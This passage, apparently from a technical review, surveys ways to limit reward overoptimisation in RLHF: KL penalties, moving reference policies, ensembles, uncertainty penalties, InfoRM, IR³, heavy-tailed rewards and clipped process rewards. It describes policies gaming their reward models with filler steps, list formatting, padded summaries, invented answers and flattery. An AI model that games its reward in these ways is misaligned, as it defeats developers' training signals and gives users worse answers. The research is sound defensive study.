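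With clipping, responses grew longer as the reward rose, which accounts for much of the raw win rate. The form of the limit on each update also mattered more than the KL penalty. Removing the KL penalty lowered the average on the general tests to 0.505 with clipping and to 0.572 with the new term. But the new term slows learning, and the comparison does not hold the distance from the starting model fixed, so stopping the clipped run earlier might have preserved some of the same abilities.

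On mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, Çağatan and colleagues stress-tested GRPO and the penalty by making up to 16 passes over each batch. GRPO became unstable at about 8 passes and had collapsed in most set-ups by 16. The penalty extended the stable range, though the smallest and largest of the three base models still broke down at 16 passes. Accuracy was otherwise similar, except that the penalty scored lower on grade-school problems with two of the models. The largest model in any of these experiments had 8 billion parameters.

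### Moving the reference policy

A fixed reference policy has a separate problem, even when the reward is accurate. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that training can make the best response almost disappear while the average reward rises. They call this coverage collapse, where coverage means how often a policy writes the best response. This is different from the coverage coefficient.

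Policy gradient training can start by making the best response less likely. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 10%, and the second best has a reward of 0.95 and a probability of 40%. The other 50% is spread over thousands of responses with a reward of 0, so the average reward is 0.48. If each response has its own parameter, the gradient for that parameter is the response's probability times its advantage, which is 0.052 for the best response and 0.188 for the second best. A response gains probability only if its gradient exceeds the average over the policy's output, here about 0.080. The best response therefore loses probability because it is less common than the second best.

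Their theorem uses a constructed example with one prompt, rewards of at most 1 and a starting policy that gives the best response with probability at least 1/6. In this example, basic policy-gradient training needs a number of steps that grows exponentially in 1/√g to get within g of the best reward, even with exact gradients and a KL penalty of any strength. The penalty must be weak to allow a policy that close to the optimum, and a weak penalty has little effect until the probability of the best response is almost zero.

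The remedy is to use a strong KL penalty and periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, so that each round makes a small improvement. If the starting policy needs C attempts on average to produce a best response, then after t exact rounds the gap to the best reward is at most β·log(C)/t. With C = 6 and β = 1, the gap falls below 0.1 after 18 rounds. For approximate rounds, Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove a similar bound if each round comes close enough to its own optimum. They also find that ratio clipping complements the KL penalty by keeping a few very large ratios from inflating the amount of data needed, but cannot replace it.

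The full convergence results cover policies that adjust weights on fixed features, and they treat a response as a single unit instead of a sequence of tokens. More importantly here, they assume the reward is correct. When the reference is reset to the current policy after each round, the policy after t exact rounds is proportional to π_ref·exp(t·r/β), which is the optimum for a fixed reference policy with coefficient β/t. Twenty rounds at β = 1 therefore give the same policy as a single penalty with coefficient 0.05. Resetting the reference removes the limit on total distance from π_ref, so with a learned reward model the policy can follow the reward model's errors much further.

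### The price of a limit on movement

A limit on distance takes no account of why the policy moved. Consider three habits that a policy might adopt on every response to some prompt:

| New habit | Frequency under the reference policy | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening with "Certainly" | 1% | 4.6 | 99 |
| Giving a confident, invented answer | 30% | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Giving a correct proof | 0.1% | 6.9 | 999 |

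The harmful habit requires the least KL divergence from the reference policy because that policy already has the habit to some degree. The harmless habit requires almost four times as much, and the real improvement requires the most. Switching from KL to χ² widens these differences. BSPO may not help either, since invented answers can be common in preference data, where Zheng and colleagues' reward model already scored them too highly.

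Increasing the penalty does not solve this. Suppose the reward model scores the invented answer one point above the alternatives. Giving that answer every time instead of 30% of the time raises the average proxy reward by 0.7, so the penalty outweighs the gain only if β exceeds about 0.58. At that β, the policy would switch to giving the correct proof every time only if the proof scored about four points higher than the policy's usual answers.

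## The case for estimating and correcting the reward model's errors

A limit on how far the policy can move applies to an invented answer and a correct proof alike, even if the reward model is wrong about only one of them. A more direct approach is to estimate how wrong the score could be for each response and give less credit where the possible error is large. Another is to correct the reward model itself, by training it differently or by collecting labels for the responses the policy now produces. These methods usually require more computation or labeling than a clip or a KL penalty, and each misses some kinds of error.

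### Optimising a lower bound

Suppose a reward model scores one response 1.5, give or take 1.0, and another 0.8, give or take 0.1. Maximising the score favours the first. A pessimistic method uses the lower end of each range, 0.5 and 0.7, and so favours the second. The case for using the lower end is that optimisation selects for high scores, so it finds overrated responses far more often than underrated ones.

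Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, work out the theory for a linear reward, θ·φ(x,y). Here φ is a fixed list of d features of the prompt and response, and θ holds their weights. They fit θ to n comparisons and record what the comparisons covered in a matrix Σ, the average of ΔΔᵀ, where Δ is the difference between the two responses' features. With high probability, the true weights lie in a region around the estimate θ̂ whose size f shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). The worst weights in this region give a policy the value

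θ̂·g − f·√(gᵀΣ⁻¹g),

where g is the policy's average feature vector minus that of a reference. The pessimistic policy maximises this lower bound.

For example, suppose the responses differ by one unit in only the first feature in 990 of 1,000 comparisons, and they differ by one unit in only the second feature in the other ten. The square root is then about 1 for a response one unit above the reference in the first feature, and 10 for a response one unit above it in the second. With f = 0.1, the margins of error are 0.1 and 1.0, as in the opening example.

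Like PAR and the log-sigmoid, the lower bound needs a reference because comparisons only reveal differences between scores. Zhu and colleagues consider two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them reveals nothing about the weight of the first feature, so the margin on either score alone can be arbitrarily large even though the margin on their difference is small.

The pessimistic policy's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to the margin of error on the best policy. As with χPO, the data must therefore cover the best policy well, but they need not cover every other policy. Zhu and colleagues also construct a problem with four possible responses in which maximising the estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is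 the number of comparisons.

The guarantee weakens quickly when scores can be large, because near-certain preferences carry little information about the size of the gap between two scores. The size f contains a factor of about 5 if no score can exceed 1 in absolute value, and about 150 if the limit is 5. Keeping the same guarantee at the higher limit would take almost 900 times as many comparisons.

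The theory also assumes that the features are fixed and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Zhu and colleagues note that it may not be possible to implement the algorithm directly when the reward model is a full neural network. They regard a penalty for moving away from the original policy as a rough form of pessimism. A more specific correction needs another way to estimate the margin of error.

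### Ensembles of reward models

A common method is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and

mean − λ·variance,

where λ sets the price of disagreement. The mean is not pessimistic, since one member that greatly overrates a response can raise it. The minimum is safe as long as at least one member does not overrate the response, but it can be too cautious. The variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance. In their experiments, most reasonable values of λ worked well.

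Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data with different random seeds. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

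The best-of-n experiments sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones (the abstract gives 70%), compared with the average result for a single reward model. Using the ensemble's minimum reward, or its mean with a penalty for variance, led to no overoptimisation with either kind of label. Using the mean alone led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

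Overoptimisation was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss in performance. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. Ensembles of four or five members did better than ensembles of three, and the results suggest that adding more members would help little.

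### When every member makes the same mistake

Disagreement within an ensemble reveals an error only if some of its reward models avoid that error. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this with human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* They pretrained five versions of T5, an older language model, from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each version five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 had similar accuracy on held-out data, but two models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

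Ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining than when they differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-n sampling for summaries, with the largest models and the mean score, ensembles with different pretraining had a win rate of 90% over the starting policy, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single models. Using a more cautious rule than the mean made little difference.

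Reward hacking persisted under PPO, even when the reward models in the ensemble had different pretraining. Answers in list form made up about 8% of the helpfulness data, but about half of the policy's answers after training. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the models in the ensemble rewarded these patterns.

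The following made-up example shows why a penalty for disagreement doesn't help in such cases:

| Response | True reward | Three members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5·variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct answer | 2 | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Off-topic answer | −1 | 6.0, 0.5, 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| Long list with a false claim | 0 | 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.00 |

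The mean ranks the off-topic answer above the correct one, and both pessimistic rules correct this. But the list ranks first under all three rules. The members' scores for it vary even less than their scores for the correct answer, so its penalty is smaller.

Adding members to the ensemble doesn't solve this either. If each member's error has a standard deviation of 1 and any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average of k members has an error variance of 0.8 + 0.2/k. Its standard deviation is 0.92 for five members and never falls below 0.89. The members' scores for a given response have a standard deviation of only about 0.45, so estimating the error from their disagreement gives about half its real size.

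Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. Policy training can move responses into regions where all members of an ensemble extrapolate in the same wrong way.

The sources of the labels may explain why Coste and colleagues found ensembles more effective. Random label flips do not favour lists or long answers, so they do not lead the ensemble members to reward the same superficial features. If the gold model overrates long answers, a proxy that copies this preference also counts as correct in their experiment. Human judgments, or a judge with different training, can reveal this error. The evidence from human preferences is therefore more relevant to deployed models, though the policies and reward models in those experiments were small.

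An ensemble of five needs five reward models in memory and five scores per response, and pretraining each model separately takes five pretraining runs. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less memory and compute, in which the members share most of the network and differ only in a final layer or in small trainable additions called LoRA adapters. Sharing more of the network makes the members more likely to make the same errors.

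### Averaging the weights

Weight-averaged reward models (WARM), which Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues introduced in 2024, further reduce the memory and computation needed during policy training. Developers still have to train several reward models, but they then average the parameters into one model, so only one model has to be kept in memory and each response is scored only once. According to *UMM-RM*, this averaging makes scores more reliable on responses unlike the training data.

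If the members differed only in their final linear layer, averaging their weights would give exactly the mean of their scores. In the example above, the merged model would give the off-topic answer 2.5 and the list 4.0, so the correct answer would still come last. In a full network, averaging the weights only approximates the mean score, but an error shared by all the members is still likely to survive. The merged model also gives no measure of the members' disagreement, and therefore no lower bound. Eisenstein and colleagues add that work on weight averaging has used only members with shared pretraining, which are less diverse than members pretrained separately.

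### Uncertainty from a single reward model

A single reward model can also supply a margin of error. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, start from the embedding e, the list of numbers that the reward model's final layer turns into a score. Their margin is

U = b·√(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where M is the sum of eeᵀ over all responses in the preference data, plus a small constant on the diagonal, and b depends on the data and the desired confidence. The margin is small for embeddings like those in the data and large for unusual ones. They prove that the reward error is at most U plus a constant with the chosen probability, if the network is infinitely wide.

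The calculation takes little compute because M has to be inverted only once. If the embedding has 4,096 numbers, which is typical for a model with 7 billion parameters, each margin takes about 17 million multiplications, a negligible amount compared with scoring a response.

Zhang and colleagues tested the margin with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy. The margin rose as the gap between the proxy reward and the gold score grew. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models tracked this gap much less well, and on summaries the correlation was negative. Disagreement among three 7-billion-parameter models tracked it about as well as the single model's margin did, but took much more compute.

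Their training method, adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO), subtracts b·√(gᵀM⁻¹g) from the average reward, where g is the difference between the average embedding of the policy's responses and that of a set of reference responses. This penalty has the same form as the one in Zhu and colleagues' lower bound, and is milder than penalising every response separately. For example, if two responses differ from the reference by +3 and −3 in a rarely seen direction, separate penalties would lower both rewards, but AdvPO subtracts nothing because the differences average to zero. This is reasonable for a linear reward model, because an error in the weight for that direction raises one response's reward by exactly as much as it lowers the other's.

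GPT-4 and human labellers compared the resulting policies. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost, leaving out ties:

| AdvPO compared with | Dialogue: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31 / 20 | 75 / 18 |
| PPO with the same reference responses | 35.5 / 25 | 55 / 39 |
| Three 7B reward models with a variance penalty | 29.3 / 21.9 | 60 / 33 |
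| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

On summaries, AdvPO's lead over PPO falls from 57 to 16 percentage points when PPO also uses the reference responses. Much of the 57-point lead therefore depends on good reference responses, which someone has to write or select.

The margin can also be too small because M is built from the embeddings themselves. The theory of Zhu and colleagues avoids this problem by using the differences within each pair. Suppose all 10,000 comparisons are between responses with embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same in both responses, so the comparisons give no evidence about whether more of it is good, but it still contributes to M. As a result, a new response at (2, 0) gets a margin of 0.02b, only twice that of the training response at (1, 1). Similarly, if every answer in the data contains some flattery, the margin could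 stay small when the policy doubles the amount.

Eisenstein and colleagues object more broadly that both methods' margins cover uncertainty from the limited number of comparisons, but not flaws in the features the model learned in pretraining. If a correct proof and a plausible false one have nearly the same embedding, they get nearly the same score and margin.

### A reward model with a bottleneck

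Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, try to stop the reward model from using irrelevant features in the first place. Their reward model compresses each response into a short random code and computes the score from that code. Training maximises

log σ(r_w − r_l) − η·(KL_w + KL_l),

where the first term is the usual objective for fitting comparisons, and each KL term measures how far the distribution of a response's code is from a standard normal distribution. The weight η sets how strongly training compresses the code.

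A coordinate that ignores the response follows the standard normal distribution and incurs no penalty. Shifting its mean by 2 to encode some feature adds a penalty of 2 nats. Training therefore keeps a feature in the code only if it improves the predicted preferences enough to outweigh its penalty. This removes details that don't help predict the labels, but a bias that does help, such as a preference among the labellers for longer responses, can stay.

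In a simulation with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, the gold score kept rising with InfoRM but fell late in training with an ordinary reward model, whether the labels were clean or 25% of them were flipped. With human preference data and GPT-4 as judge, InfoRM won 43% of helpfulness comparisons and lost 24% against an ensemble with a variance penalty, and won 41% and lost 26% against WARM. Adding InfoRM to either method improved that method's results, so InfoRM's bottleneck seems to correct some errors that averaging does not.

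InfoRM needs only one reward model at each stage and no extra labels. Its codes also provide a warning sign. Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify overoptimised responses, such as repetitive text or needless refusals, and found that most had codes far from those of the starting model's responses. Their Cluster Separation Index measures this in three steps:

1. Group the policy's responses into clusters by their codes.
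2. Measure the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response from the starting model.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster and add up the results.

If 90 responses form a cluster at a distance of 0.5 and ten form one at a distance of 20, the index is 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 20 = 245. In one run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Developers could treat such a jump as a signal to stop training, though Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the index reacts with some delay and requires generating responses to test prompts.

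Because the index uses the nearest response from the starting model, it can miss a bad habit that becomes more frequent. If 8% of the starting model's answers are lists, a cluster of lists has close neighbours among them even when half of the new answers are lists. The index may also rise when the policy learns something useful, such as a correct proof the starting model could rarely write.

### Fresh labels

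Human comparisons can reveal the reward model's errors even where the model is confident. In the three-member example, the short answer is truly 2 points better than the list, so people would prefer it 88% of the time, rather than the 12% implied by the ensemble's mean. Ten comparisons would almost certainly expose the mistake, and retraining on enough comparisons of this kind could correct it.

In iterated RLHF, developers alternate between training the policy and retraining the reward model on new labels of the policy's current responses. The 19 rounds of retraining by Ziegler and colleagues helped with summaries but not with simple stylistic tasks. Each round takes human time and another reward-model training run, and the policy can learn to exploit new errors in the reward model before the next round. Coste and colleagues leave open whether ensembles help as much when the reward model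 is retrained in this way.

Uncertainty estimates can help decide what to label. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the pair whose feature difference the existing data cover least. In the two-feature example, 90 more comparisons on the second feature would reduce its margin from 1.0 to about 0.3. If the 90 followed the original mix of comparisons, only about one would concern that feature, and its margin would be about 0.96.

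But this rule may not select the long list, because the ensemble is confident about it. Some labels should go to high-scoring responses even when the estimated uncertainty is low. Labels also cannot correct errors that the labellers also make. If they cannot spot the false claim in the list, each new comparison makes the reward model more confident in the wrong score.

### Reweighting old labels

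*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) belongs to a cheaper approach, which adapts the reward model to the current policy without new labels. The standard technique is importance weighting. If both responses in a pair came from the reference policy, the weight of that pair in the reward model's loss is

w = [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)]·[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)].

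Pairs of responses that the current policy is likely to generate then count for more. This weighting matters most when the reward model is too simple to be accurate on every response and has to trade accuracy on some for accuracy on others. It has less effect on a model flexible enough to fit all the comparisons.

The method needs extra computation for the probabilities and the retraining, and a few large weights can dominate the estimate. If the policy's χ² divergence from the reference policy is the same for every prompt, n weighted comparisons carry about as much information as n/(1 + χ²)² ordinary ones. At a χ² of 4, for example, 100,000 weighted comparisons carry about as much information as 4,000 ordinary ones. Capping the weights would steady the estimate but add a bias, as truncating extreme rewards does.

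Reweighting also can't provide information about responses missing from the data, such as the earlier one-in-a-million response that grows to 1% of the policy's output. Checking whether its score is right probably requires a new label.

### Tracing the error after training

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy that has already finished training. It uses responses from the policy before and after fine-tuning, but does not need the original reward model. The method trains a new network to pick out the one response from the fine-tuned policy among several from the earlier one. Under the KL-penalised optimum, the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities equals the reward up to a scale and a constant for each prompt, so this network can reconstruct what the training rewarded.

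A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a small number of active features, then splits each score into contributions from those features. A feature counts as suspicious if it adds to the reward on known examples of hacking and its average contribution on those examples is more than two standard deviations above its usual level. Developers can remove the suspicious features' contributions from the reward and fine-tune the policy again.

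Beigi and colleagues report a correlation of at least 0.89 between the reconstructed rewards and the rewards they were meant to recover. The suspicious features identified hacked responses with over 90% precision, and the repaired policies stayed within 3% of the original model on other abilities. These are among the strongest recent results for correcting reward errors, but they cover only three well-known kinds of hacking. The method requires examples of each kind, training two extra networks, and usually another round of reinforcement learning.

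The threshold can also miss a very common hack. Suppose a feature is either present or absent, and every hacked example has it. If the feature appears in a share p of the comparison responses, its average on the hacked examples is √((1−p)/p) standard deviations above its average on the comparison responses. That is 3.4 for a feature in 8% of responses but only 1 for a feature in half of them. A threshold of 2 therefore misses any such feature that appears in more than a fifth of the comparison responses, which is more likely if they were sampled after the policy learned the hack.

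Removing the features that a check finds may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects the optimisation pressure to others. A policy that is no longer rewarded for long answers may, for example, start flattering users, so developers need to search for errors again after each correction.

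## Whether the harmful errors lie in the extreme scores

A ceiling on the reward affects only responses that score near or above it, so it protects the policy only if harmful errors produce such scores. Researchers disagree about how often they do. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) makes the main theoretical case for worrying about extreme scores. It proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when reward errors are heavy-tailed.

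### How a heavy tail defeats the KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the reward error. Their first theorem shows that, for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average while its KL divergence from the original is arbitrarily small. A language model can produce such a distribution because its reward depends only on the finished text. The policy raises the probability of every response that scores above some threshold by the same factor.

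For example, suppose that under the reference policy the chance of a score above t is 1/t² for every t ≥ 1. The average score is then 2. Only one response in 100 million scores above 10,000, and the average score of such responses is 20,000. Now let a new policy write them 0.1% of the time and otherwise behave as before. The average score rises by about 0.001 × 20,000 = 20, while the divergence is only

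KL ≈ 0.001·log(0.001/10⁻⁸) + 0.999·log(0.999) ≈ 0.0115 − 0.0010 = 0.0105.

With β = 0.02, the penalty for this change is 0.0002 points. Doing the same with responses that score above a million raises the average score by 2,000 and produces a divergence of 0.020.

An exponential tail does not allow this. If the chance of a score above t were e^(−t), a policy that scored above 10,000 on 0.1% of its responses would gain 10 points, but its KL divergence would be about 10 nats. The divergence needed to make a response common grows with the logarithm of its rarity. In an exponential tail this logarithm grows as fast as the score, while in a heavy tail it grows more slowly, so the most extreme responses add the most score per nat.

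If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence from the reference policy also has almost the same average true reward. The proxy reward can therefore rise without limit while the average true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart, and it holds regardless of how V and X are related.

The KL penalty does work if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality. At the optimum, each response's probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(U/β) = exp(V/β)·exp(X/β). Since V and X are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. As long as both factors have finite averages, the policy reaches the same true quality as it would by optimising the true reward directly with the same β, though with more KL divergence because it also favours responses with high error. Kwa and colleagues prove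 that true quality then rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that V has no upper limit.

They find the same contrast when they replace the KL penalty with a rule that keeps only responses scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, heavy-tailed independent error brings average true quality back to its starting level, while sufficiently light-tailed error lets that average grow without limit. Both results require slightly stronger conditions on the tails.

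These theorems show that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. In the example, a run that samples ten million responses from the reference policy has about a 10% chance of seeing even one that scores above 10,000. Training could still reach such responses gradually if responses with moderately high scores resemble them. Best-of-n sampling is safer because it can multiply a response's probability by at most n. To produce the extreme responses 0.1% of the time, it would need an n of about 100,000, which gives a divergence of 10.5 nats instead of 0.0105. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit: when tails fall like exp(−t^θ), the average score under best-of-n grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ).

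### How much a bounded reward can gain

Clipping each score at 5 almost eliminates the gain from extreme responses in the example. The average clipped score under the reference policy is 1.8, and each extreme response counts as 5. A policy that writes extreme responses 0.1% of the time therefore raises the average by 0.001 × (5 − 1.8) = 0.0032, compared with 20 without clipping.

The same protection holds for any reward confined to an interval of length B. Let D be the total variation distance between the two policies, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses. To get from one policy to the other, one has to move a share D of the probability from some responses to others, and no move can gain more than B per unit of probability. The average reward therefore rises by at most B·D. Pinsker's inequality states that D is at most √(KL/2), so

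gain in average reward ≤ B·√(KL/2).

With B = 4 and a divergence of 0.0105, the limit is 0.29, much more than the actual gain of 0.0032. However, the limit shrinks to zero as the divergence does, and no limit can do this for a heavy-tailed reward.

The formula is informative only below 2 nats, because above that it exceeds B, and a bounded reward can't rise by more than B anyway. Light-tailed rewards have a similar limit even without clipping. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most σ·√(2·KL), or about 4.5 standard deviations at 10 nats. Clipping therefore changes a policy's possible gain most when the reward has a heavy tail. All these limits apply to the proxy reward and don't show whether a gain reflects better responses.

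The bound has to apply to each score. Kwa and colleagues argue, without a full proof, that bounding the average does not help. Suppose the objective applies a sigmoid to the average score and then subtracts a KL penalty. A policy that writes extreme responses 0.1% of the time can push the average above 20, where the sigmoid is within a few billionths of its maximum. Better answers would then add almost nothing to the sigmoid but still increase the KL penalty, so the policies that maximize the objective hardly improve on the reference. If the sigmoid applies to each score instead, as in PAR, the extreme responses together add at most 0.001 to the average.

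A constraint on the average reward, like the one Moskovitz and colleagues use, has the same weakness under a heavy tail, because a few extreme scores can meet the target. Holding the KL divergence fixed may not help either. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its normal answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are. It can raise the average score by making the exploits more extreme, and stay within the KL limit by exploiting less often or lowering the quality of its normal answers. Once the exploits account for most of the score, quality matters less to the score, so Kwa and colleagues expect true quality to end up near its starting level.

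### How heavy the tails are

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. OpenAssistant's scores for random text and Starling's scores for the Llama responses both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random text were less clear. They included an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but another test was consistent with a light one. The Llama responses are the more relevant sample because a real reference policy writes fluent text.

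A sample of 16,000 contains little information about events much rarer than one in 16,000, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest score they found was 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own responses, but Llama's log-probability for that sequence was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only 0.019 (the paper prints 0.026). Favouring the better ordinary responses raises the average far more at the same divergence.

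Kwa and colleagues conclude that these reward models are probably light-tailed, and that their errors probably are too. They acknowledge that a stronger search might find worse cases. Strictly speaking, no model with a limited context length can have a heavy tail, because it has only finitely many possible inputs and therefore a highest score. For practical purposes, a model counts as heavy-tailed if its scores follow a heavy-tailed curve over the range that training can reach.

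More recent evidence on ordinary text is similar. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe widely used open reward models as approximately light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data, so to study heavy tails they had to create them by replacing each score r with sign(r)·|r|^κ. For κ = 8, a score of 1.5 becomes about 26 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. This keeps the responses in the same order, so the reward model makes the same ranking mistakes, but the highest scores count for much more.

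They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and scored the result with a stronger reward model not used in training. With a KL penalty and κ of 6, 8 or 10, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference policy. With a penalty on Rényi divergence, which at order 2 equals log(1 + χ²), the score usually rose and then levelled off. This is good evidence that stretching the top of the scale does harm even when the ranking stays the same, and it suggests that compressing the top could help. However, part of the damage may come from GRPO's usual normalisation, in which one large score can shrink the differences between the others.

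A second experiment produced extreme scores by attacking the reward model. A small policy learned to write token sequences for an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which scored them without seeing the prompt. Such attacks can produce nonsense that scores well. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a much heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. Rényi penalties reduced both effects.

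This shows that a reward model can look light-tailed on ordinary text and still give very high scores to unusual text. But a tail heavier than a normal distribution's may still be light in the technical sense. The theorem also concerns scores under the reference policy, and these scores come from a policy trained to attack the reward model. In ordinary fine-tuning, then, catastrophic Goodhart remains possible and a bound is an easy way to guard against it, but there is little direct evidence that it has happened.

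### Harm from errors with light tails

Gao, Schulman and Hilton repeatedly observed overoptimisation, which would be rare if light tails were enough to make the KL penalty safe. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that reward error and true quality are not independent, because responses with a large error may also have features that people dislike. They also say that better searches might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

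They give an example in which the error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of true quality, yet still does harm. True quality V follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses (V above 1 or below −1) exactly, but adds normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of mediocre responses (V between −1 and 1).

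Among responses that score above 1, average true quality is about 0.74. Among those that score above 3, it is only about 0.34, because 97% of them are mediocre responses with a large positive error. Raising the threshold much further brings the average back up, but only towards 1 (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0). If the error were independent of quality, the average would rise without limit.

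A ceiling on the reward would help here even though no score is extreme. With a ceiling at 1, a score of 3 earns no more reward than a score of 1, so the policy can keep the higher average quality of 0.74. A ceiling at 5 would prevent almost none of the damage. Whether the harmful errors lie "in the extreme scores" therefore depends on where the ceiling is. A ceiling low enough to stop these errors also removes the incentive to write the few responses that deserve a 3.

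### What a bound does to different errors

Light-tailed errors can thus be harmful, and a bound affects some of them much more than others:

| Error | Example | Effect of a bound |
|---|---|---|
| A rare, extreme score | Garbled text that scores 10,000 | Removes nearly all of its influence |
| Small rewards that add up | Hundreds of filler steps that score 0.9 each | Helps if it limits the total, but not if it only limits each step |
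| A bias at ordinary scores | An extra 0.6 points for a longer answer | Leaves the bias in place until the score nears the ceiling |
| A bad response with the highest score | Code that passes its tests but fails on other inputs | None |

### Small rewards that add up

A process reward model scores each step of a mathematical solution instead of the whole response. It estimates whether the step is correct, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy then receives the sum of these scores, plus a success reward if the final answer is right. This sum has no upper limit, even though each step score does, because the policy can always add another step.

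Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that a policy quickly learns to gain reward by adding filler steps. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics problems. The policy learned to write steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which the reward model scored above 0.9 although they contributed nothing. Later steps shrank to single words or emoji. One such response received a total reward of 146. A correct final answer added only 5, so six filler steps at 0.9 each added more reward than solving the problem.

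They propose two remedies. The first, Clip, replaces a step score r with

min(r − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. Good steps earn 0 and poor steps earn a negative reward, so adding steps can never raise the total. Subtracting η is essential here. If one only capped each score at 0.5, a hundred filler steps would still earn 50 points.

The second remedy, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step gets no such reward, since the success reward covers it, and the step before it gets its full score. For four steps with scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.90, the rewards are 0.10, −0.15, 0.95 and 0. They add up to 0.90, the score of the first step, because all the other scores cancel. The total is therefore at most 1, however many steps the policy writes. The same cancellation applies from any later step onward, so the policy can't increase the remaining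 total by padding the rest of the solution.

The table gives accuracy on the MATH test, both when the model always picks its most likely next token and when it samples:

| Training reward | Most likely token, % | Sampling, % |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Success reward only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Success + raw step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Success + normalised step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
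| Success + normalised step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Success + Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Success + Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Success + Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Training on raw step scores lowered accuracy well below that of the starting model within one pass over the training data. Normalising the scores only delayed the collapse, while both remedies prevented it. This is clear evidence that bounding the total score can stop this kind of reward hacking.

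The step scores added little. Compared with the success reward alone, the best combination gained 0.86 percentage points when the model always chose the most likely token and 1.15 points when it sampled. On a test of 5,000 problems, 0.86 points is about one standard error. Across six models with up to 7 billion parameters, combining Clip and Delta improved on the success reward with one exception, on one measure. The bounds therefore made the process reward model safe to use, but the success reward accounted for most of the improvement.

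### A bias at ordinary scores

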